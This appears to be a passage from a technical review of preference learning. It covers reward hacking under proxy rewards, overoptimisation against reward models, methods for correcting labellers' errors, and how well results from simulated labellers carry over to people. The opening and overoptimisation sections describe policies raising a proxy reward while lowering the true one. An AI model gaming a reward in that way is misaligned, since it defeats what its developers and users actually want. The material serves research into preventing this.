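Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that people choose proxies that work for the behaviour they have in mind. The paper therefore requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward across the situations a base policy, such as the starting model, encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive roughly as people do. Optimising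 average speed broke this correlation and reduced the true reward below its starting level.

Their remedy is to replace KL with the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability under the base policy. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL of 0.15 has a χ² of about 100,000, because it makes some outputs ten million times more likely and χ² squares that ratio, whereas KL takes its logarithm.

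A short calculation shows why this gives a guarantee. Rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward, plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that no policy can raise the average remainder by more than √[(1 − r²)·χ²], so

true gain ≥ (1/r) · {proxy gain − √[(1 − r²)·χ²]}

The true reward is guaranteed to improve if the proxy gain exceeds 0.44√χ² when r = 0.9, or 0.87√χ² when r = 0.5. The guarantee holds even if the error has a heavy tail, as long as its variance is finite. However, it can be very conservative because it assumes the worst possible remainder.

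Laidlaw and colleagues also compare policies by the situations they reach, not only by their actions. A driver who steers slightly further left at every moment takes nearly the same actions as before but ends up off the road. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and RLHF, penalising changes in situations gave a higher true reward than penalising changes in actions. χ² was also less sensitive than KL to the size of the penalty. Comparing situations does not by itself fix the problem with KL, because the proof by Kwa and colleagues applies in that case too.

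### Why accuracy is a poor guide to the trained policy

Researchers often judge a reward model by the share of held-out comparisons it predicts correctly. This accuracy reflects its typical errors, but the result of optimisation depends on its errors on the outputs it scores highest.

The reward model in the first table ranks 99.9% of pairs correctly, yet best-of-1,000 achieves a true reward of only 1.5. If a reward model instead has independent, normally distributed errors that cut its accuracy to 80%, its correlation with the true reward is about 0.81, so best-of-1,000 achieves 0.81 × 3.24 ≈ 2.6. The less accurate reward model selects much better outputs because none of its errors is extreme.

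The spread of the scores matters as well. As s increases in ideal KL-penalised training, the true reward changes at a rate equal to

correlation × SD(proxy reward) × SD(true reward)

where SD is the standard deviation over the current policy's outputs. Dividing every proxy reward by ten leaves the ranking and the accuracy unchanged, but with the same penalty the true reward initially rises only a tenth as fast. A very accurate reward model can therefore be a slow teacher if it gives similar scores to everything the policy currently writes. Random labelling errors also flatten the scores, so they can slow training even when the ranking survives, although GRPO's rescaling largely avoids this.

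A reward model's performance on held-back data can be a poor guide to how it behaves under optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues trained sets of 25 reward models, and those of the largest size had similar accuracy on Reddit summaries (71.4% ± 0.8). Yet two reward models with different pretraining gave their highest score to different outputs, out of 16, more than half the time. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on correct labels. Optimising against the one with the highest loss on held-back data did not lead to overoptimisation, while optimising against others with lower losses did.

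Gao, Schulman and Hilton found weak evidence in the other direction. Reward models with the same loss on held-back data tended to reach similar gold scores at n = 1,000, whether the loss came from a small model or from little data. The two findings are compatible because Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models ranged from nearly useless to good, while Coste and colleagues compared near-identical ones. Held-back loss can be used to rule out a bad reward model, but it may not be enough to pick the best of several similar ones.

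Accuracy is an even weaker guide to label quality when the test labels come from the same labellers as the training labels. If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, a perfect reward model scores only 75%, while one that exactly copies a bias shared by the labellers can score 100%. The dataset that gives the higher accuracy may therefore train the worse policy.

### Tests in 2026

Overoptimisation still occurs with newer models, as it did with the small judge in Plesner and colleagues' 2026 coding experiments. It also occurs without a separate reward model: the 2024 work on direct alignment algorithms found a similar rise and fall in quality for methods such as DPO.

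Aouad and colleagues (2026) also asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their theory suggests letting the amount of optimisation, K, grow in step with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would add log 500 ≈ 6.2 to K, whatever the value of p. For best-of-n, this means n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The rule doesn't give a starting value for K, because p is unknown for real data.

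The theory assumes that true rewards are normally distributed. In a check of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, the gold scores were skewed towards low values for every prompt, most strongly for a creative-writing one. The predicted growth in peak reward still fitted well, so the prediction does not seem to depend on exact normality.

The peaks are a best case, because finding them requires access to the gold reward. A team working with human labels cannot see where the peak is and may stop too early or too late. The right stopping point may also move when some labels are flipped, so a value of n tuned on clean simulated data could be too high for the team's real labels.

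## Can the learning method correct for labellers' errors?

A learning method can compensate for random errors if it has a reasonably accurate estimate of how common they are, and it can often detect isolated wrong labels. It cannot remove a bias that labellers share unless evidence besides their labels reveals it.

The choice of method can make a large difference. Cheng and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to press a button, using a teacher that gave the wrong answer 30% of the time. With the same number of labels, the standard learner PEBBLE succeeded in 22% of attempts and their own method, RIME, in 80%.

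### Losses that assume a known error rate

Let z be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model was. The ordinary loss for a label is L(z) = −log σ(z). The opposite label would have a loss of L(−z), which equals L(z) + z. Two common losses combine these terms, using an assumed error rate ε:

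conservative DPO: (1 − ε)·L(z) + ε·L(−z) = L(z) + ε·z

robust DPO: [(1 − ε)·L(z) − ε·L(−z)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(z) − ε·z/(1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO applies label smoothing, an older technique from classification. At ε = 0.2, it gives the observed label's loss a weight of 0.8 and the opposite label's loss a weight of 0.2. Robust DPO, the version that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan analysed, gives them weights of 1.33 and −0.33 at the same ε.

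The negative weight makes the average loss equal the loss on the true label. If labels are right 80% of the time, the true label's loss gets a weight of 1.33 when the label is right and −0.33 when it is wrong, which averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. The other label's loss gets an average weight of 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.

The correction increases variance. In the earlier example of two summaries one point apart, the ordinary losses for the two possible labels are 0.31 and 1.31. The corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65, which are 1.67 times as far apart. In general, the correction multiplies the variance that comes from the labels by 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor by which random errors raise the number of labels needed. It restores the size of the learned score gaps but not the information lost to the errors, so the learner still needs the extra labels. The corrected loss for a single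 stored label also keeps falling as z grows, so a large network may keep widening the gap even when that label is wrong.

Conservative DPO changes the ordinary loss in the opposite direction. It discourages large gaps between the scores of the two responses, which makes the policy less likely to memorise a wrong label but shrinks the gaps more than the label errors already do. When 20% of labels are wrong at random, setting the smoothing rate to 20% lowers the limit on the fitted gap for a clear-cut pair from 1.39 to 0.75.

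If the real error rate is ε and the learner assumes a, robust DPO behaves as if the remaining error rate were

(ε − a) / (1 − 2a)

Underestimating the error rate is safer than overestimating it. If 20% of labels are wrong but the learner assumes 10%, the effect is the same as leaving 12.5% of labels wrong, which is still better than 20%. If it assumes 30%, the effective error rate is −25%, meaning that the learner exaggerates preferences. It fits a real 70% preference as 80%, and for any preference above 83% it widens the gap between the two options without limit.

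*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) compared these losses on human safety comparisons, without adding labelling errors. According to one safety classifier, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 27% of test prompts after ordinary DPO, 38% after conservative DPO and 7% after robust DPO. Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on all four models, and robust DPO did better on three. The labels' error rate is unknown, so these results do not show that robust DPO corrected for labelling errors. They may only reflect how strongly each loss trains the policy, because robust DPO pushes every gap between preferred and rejected responses wider, while conservative DPO limits it.

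Cai and colleagues provide better evidence. They simulated checkers whose errors matched the correction's assumptions, and the corrected rewards worked almost as well as error-free ones.

### Filtering labels that contradict the reward model

RIME checks each label against the reward model during training, without needing the error rate. If the reward model gives every correct label a probability of at least 82%, correct labels have a loss of at most 0.2, while wrong labels have a probability of at most 18% and a loss of at least 1.7. RIME trains on labels whose loss is below a threshold of this kind, which it relaxes early in training. It reverses labels that the reward model gives a probability below 0.1%, and leaves out those in between.

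An untrained reward model is bad at detecting wrong labels, so RIME first trains it to predict how unfamiliar each situation is, which is the signal the agent uses to explore before any labels arrive. On the button task with 30% errors, the success rate was 22% with neither this warm start nor filtering, 26% with the warm start alone, 65% with filtering alone, and 80% with both.

Cheng and colleagues also added other methods to PEBBLE. The table shows the results at a 30% error rate. The scores for the first two tasks are success rates, and the score for the third is the total reward for walking.

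| Method | Button Press | Hammer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 22% | 9% | 431 |
| With label smoothing | 28% | 4% | 425 |
| Dropping the labels with the highest loss | 74% | 38% | 572 |
| RIME | 80% | 59% | 741 |

The real error rate here was 30%. Label smoothing was unlikely to work well because its setting corresponded to a rate of 5%. The dropping rule had an advantage because it removed up to 30% of the labels, which happened to match the real rate.

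With an error-free teacher, RIME's average performance matched or beat PEBBLE's on all four tasks tested, although the warm start may explain the gains. RIME still needs more labels when more of them are wrong. With 10,000 labels, its success rate on the button task fell from 92% when 20% of the labels were wrong to 39% when 30% were. The 80% success rate in the table required 20,000 labels.

The simulated errors also suited RIME, because if all errors are random flips, a label that strongly contradicts a good reward model is probably wrong. But if most labellers favour long answers, the reward model learns to favour them too, and RIME may discard or reverse the labels that favour shorter ones.

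In a small test, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward written by experts, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and did much better than PEBBLE. Some of those contradictions may have been reasonable differences of opinion about what a good backflip looks like.

### Tracing errors with influence functions

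An influence function checks labels against a trusted reference set instead of the model's own predictions. It estimates how the reward model's loss on the reference set would change if one training label counted slightly more. Labels that would raise the loss are suspect. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) made this computationally feasible for an 8-billion-parameter reward model by compressing the gradient for each label from 42 million numbers to about 65,000.

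Researchers took 15,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF and reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour the longer response. Their reference set contained 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response was preferred. Their method scored a randomly chosen reversed label as more suspect than a randomly chosen unchanged one 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for simpler scoring methods. In a similar test with 4.2% of labels reversed to favour sycophantic responses, the figure was 71%.

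These scores are too imprecise for automatic correction. A threshold that catches 80% of the reversed length labels also flags 34% of the others, so only about one in seven flagged labels is a reversed one.

Min and colleagues also searched the original human labels for errors. Four annotators, two of whom had co-written the paper, judged the 100 most suspect pairs without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with 47 of the labels, agreed with 38 and called 15 pairs ties. In a random sample of 100, they disagreed with only 13. Reversing all 100 suspect labels would have corrected 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong, but rechecking them by hand would have found errors more than three times as fast as rechecking labels at random.

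Reversing suspect labels in the altered dataset raised the reward model's accuracy on the reference pairs by up to 14%. It slightly lowered accuracy on pairs in which the longer response was better. The test was favourable to this method because the added errors all marked the longer response as better, while the shorter response was always the better one in the reference pairs.

### Error rates that vary between examples

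Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own error rate, εₓ. If the policy gives the observed label a probability of P, their flip-aware loss is

−log[(1 − εₓ)·P + εₓ·(1 − P)]

Ibarz and colleagues used this loss for Atari games, with εₓ fixed at 5%. Xu and colleagues instead predict εₓ from the lengths of the two responses, how likely the policy is to write them, and their scores. They alternate between training this predictor and training the policy.

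The table uses Xu and colleagues' formulas to show how strongly a single label pushes the gap between two scores, assuming a 20% error rate throughout.

| Probability the policy gives the label | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Flip-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

A label to which the policy assigns a low probability has the most effect under robust DPO and much less under the flip-aware loss. Reducing the label's effect helps if the policy is right and the label is wrong, but early in training the policy may be wrong and the label right. The paper's two main proofs have a related weakness. One shows that the policy learns the right preferences if the error rates are known, and the other that the predictor learns the right error rates if the preferences are known.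 In practice, neither is known at the start. In a test with 20% errors, skipping an initial period of training for the predictor cut accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues reversed labels using a randomly chosen formula based on the same kinds of features. The next table gives results for Pythia-1B, a small language model. Accuracy is measured on clean test pairs, and win rates are against the starting model. HH_Golden is the easier dataset because its chosen and rejected responses come from different sources.

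| Method | UltraFeedback accuracy at 0%, 20% and 40% errors | HH_Golden win rate at 0%, 20% and 40% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68%, 59%, 52% | 87%, 30%, 27% |
| Conservative DPO | 67%, 59%, 54% | 88%, 62%, 49% |
| Robust DPO | 70%, 62%, 48% | 77%, 54%, 54% |
| Flip-aware loss | 73%, 70%, 71% | 89%, 83%, 79% |

The flip-aware loss did not visibly hurt performance on unaltered labels, while robust DPO's win rate fell by ten points on HH_Golden. The flip-aware loss also kept nearly all its accuracy at 40% errors, but those errors followed a fixed rule, which makes the result less remarkable than it would be with random errors. The formula reversed every pair whose predicted chance of an error was at least 80%, and the method fits the same type of formula. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving their predictor only the lengths, which were evidently enough to find most of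 the reversed labels. Conservative and robust DPO were at a disadvantage because they assume the same error rate for every pair.

The benefit for written responses was also smaller on UltraFeedback. At a 40% error rate, the flip-aware policy won 70% of comparisons and the ordinary DPO policy won 64%, even though the ordinary policy's accuracy was close to chance.

This predictor cannot represent a simple preference for longer answers. It takes as input the average length of the two responses and how much their lengths differ, but not which one is longer. A labeller who always picks the longer response is wrong only when the shorter one is better. At best, the predictor can learn that labels on pairs with very different lengths are unreliable and give them less weight.

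### Labellers with different skill

A learner can also estimate a separate error rate for each labeller. Dawid and Skene published the best-known method of this kind in 1979. If labellers i and j make independent errors and each is equally accurate on every pair, their rate of agreement satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2εᵢ)(1 − 2εⱼ)

With three labellers, there are three such equations, which is enough to find all three error rates without an answer key. Suppose labellers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (1 − 2ε₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Labeller 1 therefore has an error rate of 10%, and labellers 2 and 3 have error rates of 20% and 30%.

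The best way to combine their votes is to weight each one by log[(1 − ε)/ε], which gives 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The two weaker labellers together only just outvote the best one. Weighting helps most when skill varies widely. In the earlier example, where half the labellers were perfect and half guessed, identifying the guessers halved the number of labels needed. If all labellers are equally skilled, weighting cannot help, and errors in the estimated weights make the result slightly worse.

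When labellers share mistakes, the equations can attribute the errors to the wrong person. Suppose labeller 1 is always right, while labellers 2 and 3 share a bias that makes them wrong on the same 30% of pairs. They agree with each other every time and with labeller 1 on 70% of pairs. The equations then give labellers 2 and 3 an error rate of zero and labeller 1 a rate of 30%. A person with unusual but reasonable taste would look unskilled for the same reason.

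### Describing the evaluator to the model

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the flawed feedback but tells the model about the flaw by describing the evaluator in each training prompt. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator, in the hope that the model will answer to suit that evaluator instead.

In one experiment, the model checked a user's answer to a simple addition problem, and half of the answers were wrong. The reward for accepting a wrong answer varied from 0.5 to 1.5, while the reward for rejecting it was always 1. The prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, from 33% for the lowest reward to 100% for the highest. At test time, the prompt gave a suggestibility of 0%, which had never appeared in training. Accuracy averaged 74%, compared with 52% for training without descriptions and 48% for training with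 randomly shuffled ones. The model learned to use the description in six of nine runs.

In training, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than accepting it whenever the described suggestibility was below 67%. The model therefore only had to extend that behaviour to lower percentages, without working out how a better evaluator than any in training would judge. Harris and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep by testing versions at an unseen low level of suggestibility, and that test requires some correct answers.

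The other experiment used example articles instead of rewards. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on political articles written from four partisan viewpoints, with the viewpoint named in the prompt, and then asked for unbiased writing. A language-model judge rated 65% of paired responses as even-handed, compared with 50% when the viewpoint wasn't named. The model scored 82% before any fine-tuning, so the method undid only part of the bias introduced by the examples.

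Neither experiment measured how much the method worsens results when the feedback is clean. In both, the researchers had created the bias themselves, so their descriptions matched it exactly. Harris and colleagues argue that describing a flaw in feedback is easier than giving feedback without it. This is plausible for a known problem such as a preference for agreement, but people can't describe a bias they haven't noticed.

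### What labels alone cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants, because different combinations of goals and mistakes produce the same behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem.

If labellers choose A over B 70% of the time, several error rates could explain it. They may make no errors and prefer A 70% of the time, prefer A 83% of the time with a 20% error rate, or all prefer A with a 30% error rate. They could even all prefer B and choose wrongly 70% of the time. Comparing many pairs can help identify random errors, because when labels are flipped at a uniform rate, the estimated score gaps from A to B and from B to C don't sum to the gap from A to C. A length bias doesn't cause this mismatch, so this check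 can't detect it.

In the influence-function study, detecting wrong labels depended heavily on outside information. When Min and colleagues replaced their reference set with pairs in which the longer response was preferred, the chance that the method ranked a reversed label as more suspect than an untouched one fell from 80% to 20%, so it usually ranked the untouched label as more suspect.

Several kinds of extra data could separate a bias from a preference. A team could ask labellers to compare responses that differ only in padding. If labellers picked the padded version 60% of the time, about 190 comparisons would usually be enough to detect the effect. This test measures the effect of length but doesn't show whether it is a mistake. The team could then give the same people more time, the source document or better tools. If the preference for padding disappeared, they had probably mistaken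 length for quality, but if it persisted after careful reading, it would more likely be what they wanted. For some tasks, the team could check outcomes, for example by testing whether someone who has read only a summary of a post can answer questions about the post. These tests assume that careful judgements or good outcomes reflect what people want better than quick choices do, and the team can't confirm that from the labels themselves.

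A small amount of trusted data may be enough to correct labellers' errors. Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a non-expert who scored responses on the same four qualities but weighted them differently. They used influence functions, with the expert's labels as the reference set, to help adjust the non-expert's weights. Agreement between the two labellers rose by 15.8% from about 73%, and the method worked reasonably well with only 50 expert labels. However, both simulated labellers saw each quality without error, so only the weights needed correcting.

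## Do results from simulated labellers carry over to people?

Rankings of learning methods have mostly carried over from simulated labellers to people, but exact scores, label budgets and training settings have carried over less well. Few studies have trained the same system on both kinds of label. Most of those used an error-free script as the simulated labeller, so they show how people differ from a perfect labeller but not whether simulated mistakes resemble human ones.

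### Early comparisons on robots and games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. For most tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description, then compared clips lasting one to two seconds. In parallel runs, an error-free script gave the labels instead.

In robotics, human labels were between 50% and 100% as efficient as the script's. In Atari, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 from the script. If independent random errors explained the whole difference, the (1 − 2ε)² rule would imply an error rate ε of about 11% in Atari and up to 15% in robotics. The Atari figure is close to the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues later reported for contractors.

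That match may be a coincidence. Christiano and colleagues suggest other causes, including inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling, which can concentrate the labels on a narrow part of the agent's experience. They also ran each human condition only once, compared with three or five runs with the script.

Some of the differences favoured people. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the game's score. The human labellers rewarded any progress towards passing, and their agent beat one trained on the score itself. Human labels also beat the script's with Ant, a walking robot, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. A simulated labeller that starts from the programmed reward and adds errors cannot provide this kind of help. In Q\*bert, however, the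 agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

The setup of the robotics comparison also made agreement between simulated labellers and people more likely. The standard rewards for these tasks penalise large forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because people watching a video cannot see the forces. A simulated labeller that kept the penalty would probably have disagreed with people more often.

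### When the script matches the learner's assumptions

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared three reward models on labels from a script and from people. The standard model scores each moment of a clip separately and adds up the scores, which is also how the script judges a clip. The second model takes into account what came before each moment when scoring it. The third, Preference Transformer, does this too and also learns how much weight to give each moment.

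The table gives average scores under the tasks' own rewards. The arm scores are success rates. For the other tasks, a score of 100 matches an expert.

| Tasks | Labels from | Standard model | Model with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a maze | Script | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | Script | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
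| | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Script | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The standard model nearly matched Preference Transformer at walking and hopping when a script supplied the labels, but fell 21 points behind when people did. A simulation can therefore overstate how well a method works with human labels if the method's assumptions match the way the simulated labeller was built.

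With human labels, the best method for walking and hopping also changed, from the model with memory to Preference Transformer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the change comes entirely from one of the four datasets. On that dataset, Preference Transformer scored 39 with the script's labels and 69 with human labels, but scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 30 points. The dataset also had only one set of 100 human labels, and a different set might have given another result. On the other three datasets combined, Preference Transformer came first with both kinds of label.

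Kim and colleagues found that people and the script disagreed often on every type of task. In one pair, the script picked the clip in which the ant robot was closer to the goal, although the robot had flipped over. The human labeller picked the other clip, correctly following the instruction to mark down a fallen robot even if it was closer to the goal. The disagreement rate is therefore a poor estimate of human error. The labellers were the paper's authors, who knew the tasks well, so hired workers might make more mistakes.

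### Fifty people per pair

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of simulated and human labellers in robotics. The team taught a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using reward models that each learned from 1,000 labels. These labels came either from people or from an error-free script. Fifty people judged each pair of behaviours, and the majority answer became its label. For each task, the team collected labels in ten rounds during the first 190,000 training steps, then trained the policy for another 310,000 steps without new labels.

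Each figure in the table is a normalised return, averaged over that part of training and over ten runs.

| Task | Labels from | Up to 190,000 steps | After 190,000 steps | All of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | People | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| | Script | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Walk | People | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| | Script | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Run | People | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| | Script | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

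While labels were still arriving, policies trained on people's labels and policies trained on the script's labels did almost equally well. Afterwards, the policies trained on the script's labels did better on all three tasks, with the largest gap on standing.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people guide a policy less well once its behaviour is close to the target. Their data only partly fit this explanation. In the last two rounds, people's labels matched the script's less often for walking but slightly more often for standing and running, even though standing had the largest gap in performance.

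Another possible explanation is that flaws in the reward model matter more once the labels stop. The policy kept optimising against a fixed reward for 310,000 steps, with no new labels to correct that reward. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar problem when they collected all the labels at the start of training. Even with a script's labels, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Collecting human labels throughout training would show how much of the gap comes from stopping them.

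People may also have judged the task by a different standard from the programmed reward. The policy trained on human labels to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at some moments. Agreement among the labellers rose during training, from a kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The increase came just before the policies trained on their labels fell behind, which could happen if the labellers shared such a standard.

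### Why people did better at first

In the first round, people and the script judged the same pairs, taken from a robot that had not yet learned anything about the tasks. Metcalf and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels alone and then trained the policy for 20,000 steps. They also tried choosing the 100 pairs on which the 50 people agreed most or least.

| Task | Script | People, random pairs | People, highest agreement | People, lowest agreement | Labels matching the script |
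|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 71% |
| Walk | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 75% |
| Run | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 | 58% |

Human labels gave better policies than the script's labels on all three tasks, even though many contradicted the script. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to people being able to call two clips equal when both showed similar flailing, whereas the script always preferred one. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues likewise found that a script that could rate clips as equal sometimes did better than one that always picked the better clip.

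The script never labelled these pairs as ties, so every human tie counted as a mismatch, and the 58% match for running does not mean that people were wrong 42% of the time. The high scores for running are also weak evidence about label quality, because a policy trained on the programmed reward is slow to learn to run, and its performance after so few steps was probably still low and easy to match.

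Selecting the pairs with the highest agreement did worse than random selection for standing and walking, and its small advantage for running was within the normal variation between runs. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the sets with the highest and lowest agreement shared 27 of them. A team that discards disputed pairs may lose comparisons needed to train its reward model.

Majority votes make the labels in this study much less noisy than ordinary human labels. If each person were wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 50 would be wrong on fewer than 0.3% of pairs. The results are therefore weak evidence about a project that buys one label per pair. They also don't reflect the amount of labelling required, since the team gathered about 100,000 judgements per task to obtain 1,000 training labels.

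The evaluation also favoured the script, because the reward that produced the script's labels was used to score the policies. Where people wanted something different from what that reward measured, policies trained on their labels lost points for doing it. The study had ten runs per condition, but every run drew its human labels from the same pool of pairs, so the spread between runs may understate how much results would vary with a new group of labellers.

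### AlpacaFarm and simulated annotators for text

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of simulated and human labellers for language models. It is now dated, since its policies started from LLaMA 7B and its annotators were OpenAI models of that period. Unlike the robotics studies, it tested a simulated labeller that makes mistakes.

The team built 13 simulated annotators by varying the model, the prompt and the examples in the prompt. One was told to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. For each comparison used in training, the simulator drew a label from this pool of annotators and reversed it 25% of the time. The team also paid crowdworkers to label 10,000 pairs of answers, so it could train the same methods on both kinds of label.

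The pool of simulated annotators without added label flips agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. Its preferences were also similar to people's. It chose the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people, and answers containing lists 63% of the time, compared with 69% for people.

### Which AlpacaFarm results carried over

The rankings carried over well. Dubois and colleagues compared how methods ranked when trained and judged in simulation with how they ranked when trained and judged by people. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.98. Including models such as GPT-4 and an untrained LLaMA inflated this figure, because they differ so much in quality that almost any sensible judge would rank them correctly. The simulator also had no part in training them. For the models that the team trained,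 the correlation was 0.94.

Only six of the team's own models have results from both kinds of label, and two of those were trained only on example answers, not on preference labels. The other four ranked in the same order with both kinds of label, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

The sizes of the gains were less consistent. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the starting model's win rate against an older OpenAI model.

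| Method | Gain, simulated labels and judges | Gain, human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1,024 | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Training on best-of-n answers | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Training on preferred answers | −0.1 | −6.4 |

Each gain is calculated from two win rates with margins of error of nearly two points, so chance could explain much of the difference between the columns. Even so, a team that relied on the simulation might have adopted the third method expecting a gain of five points and got about one.

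For reinforcement learning, Dubois and colleagues settled on a KL coefficient of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, so a team may have to tune the coefficient again when it switches to human labels. They note that the right value depends on the scale of the reward and on when training stops, so the tenfold difference does not measure label quality.

A simulator that imitates people well may not be a good replacement for them. When people judged the results, the policy trained on human labels won 55% of comparisons, the one trained on noisy simulated labels won 43%, and the one trained on labels from a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator won 50%. The starting model won 44%.

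### Why matching agreement was not enough

Training on human labels led to overoptimisation, and so did training on labels from the noisy simulator. Training on labels from the single GPT-4 annotator did not, although that annotator agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. A researcher using the GPT-4 labels would have concluded that best-of-1,024 was much better than reinforcement learning, the opposite of the result with human labels.

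GPT-4 labelled too consistently to match people. Its answers differed from its own majority answer 10% of the time, while people differed from the majority of other people 35% of the time. The rate was 26% for the pool of 13 simulated labellers and 43% for the pool with flipped labels. A reward model can learn a consistent labeller's preferences more accurately, which leaves fewer errors for best-of-n sampling to exploit.

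Dubois and colleagues then tested the effects of the annotator pool and the added flips separately. In best-of-n, win rates without added flips kept rising with both the single GPT-4 annotator and the pool of 13. Adding flips to the single annotator seemed to be enough to cause overoptimisation, and the effect was strongest when flips were added to the full pool.

Flipping a quarter of the simulator's labels made it agree with people less. If the pool of simulated labellers matches the human majority 65% of the time before the flips, it matches about 58% of the time afterwards. So the simulator that best reproduced the training outcome matched individual human labels less well than one that failed to reproduce it.

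This success is partly due to how the team chose the flip rate. They tried 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimisation. The experiment shows that random errors at this rate are enough to cause the effect in this set-up, but not that people make random errors at this rate or that such errors caused the decline with human labels. Habits that labellers share could also have contributed, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton found overoptimisation without any labelling errors.

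AlpacaFarm's result is also a reason not to assume that stronger language models make better simulated people. A newer model may judge more accurately and consistently, which is useful for training but could make it less like a human labeller. A proper test would check whether the model and people make mistakes on the same pairs and for the same reasons. In simulated robotics, Li and colleagues (2026) found that language models' errors depend on features of the clips, but this doesn't show that people's errors follow the same pattern.

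### Labellers whose judgement changes

Most simulated labellers keep the same error rate and preferences throughout an experiment, but people's may change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful or distressing work gradually changes what labellers prefer. For example, someone who has spent hours reading about abuse might start to favour replies that offer immediate comfort over replies that ask a question or suggest practical help.

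In their model, a share f of labels comes from people in such a state, which raises their chance of preferring a comforting reply by δ. The average preference for the comforting reply rises by f × δ. In one illustration, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, so an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12, which optimisation amplifies as it does with sycophancy. At an optimisation strength of s = 10, the odds of the comforting reply more than triple.

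Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Shared working conditions would also make labellers less independent of one another. If n people work in a group and their answers have a correlation of ρ, a project has effectively

number of labellers / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent labellers. With 1,000 people in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 48. A simulation that gives every labeller independent errors would greatly overstate how precisely such a group can measure a preference.

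All these values are hypothetical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data from labellers, and most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderators, who do related but different work. Stiennon and colleagues saw little drift in their labellers' preferences, but those labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts, which may be much less distressing than conversations about self-harm.

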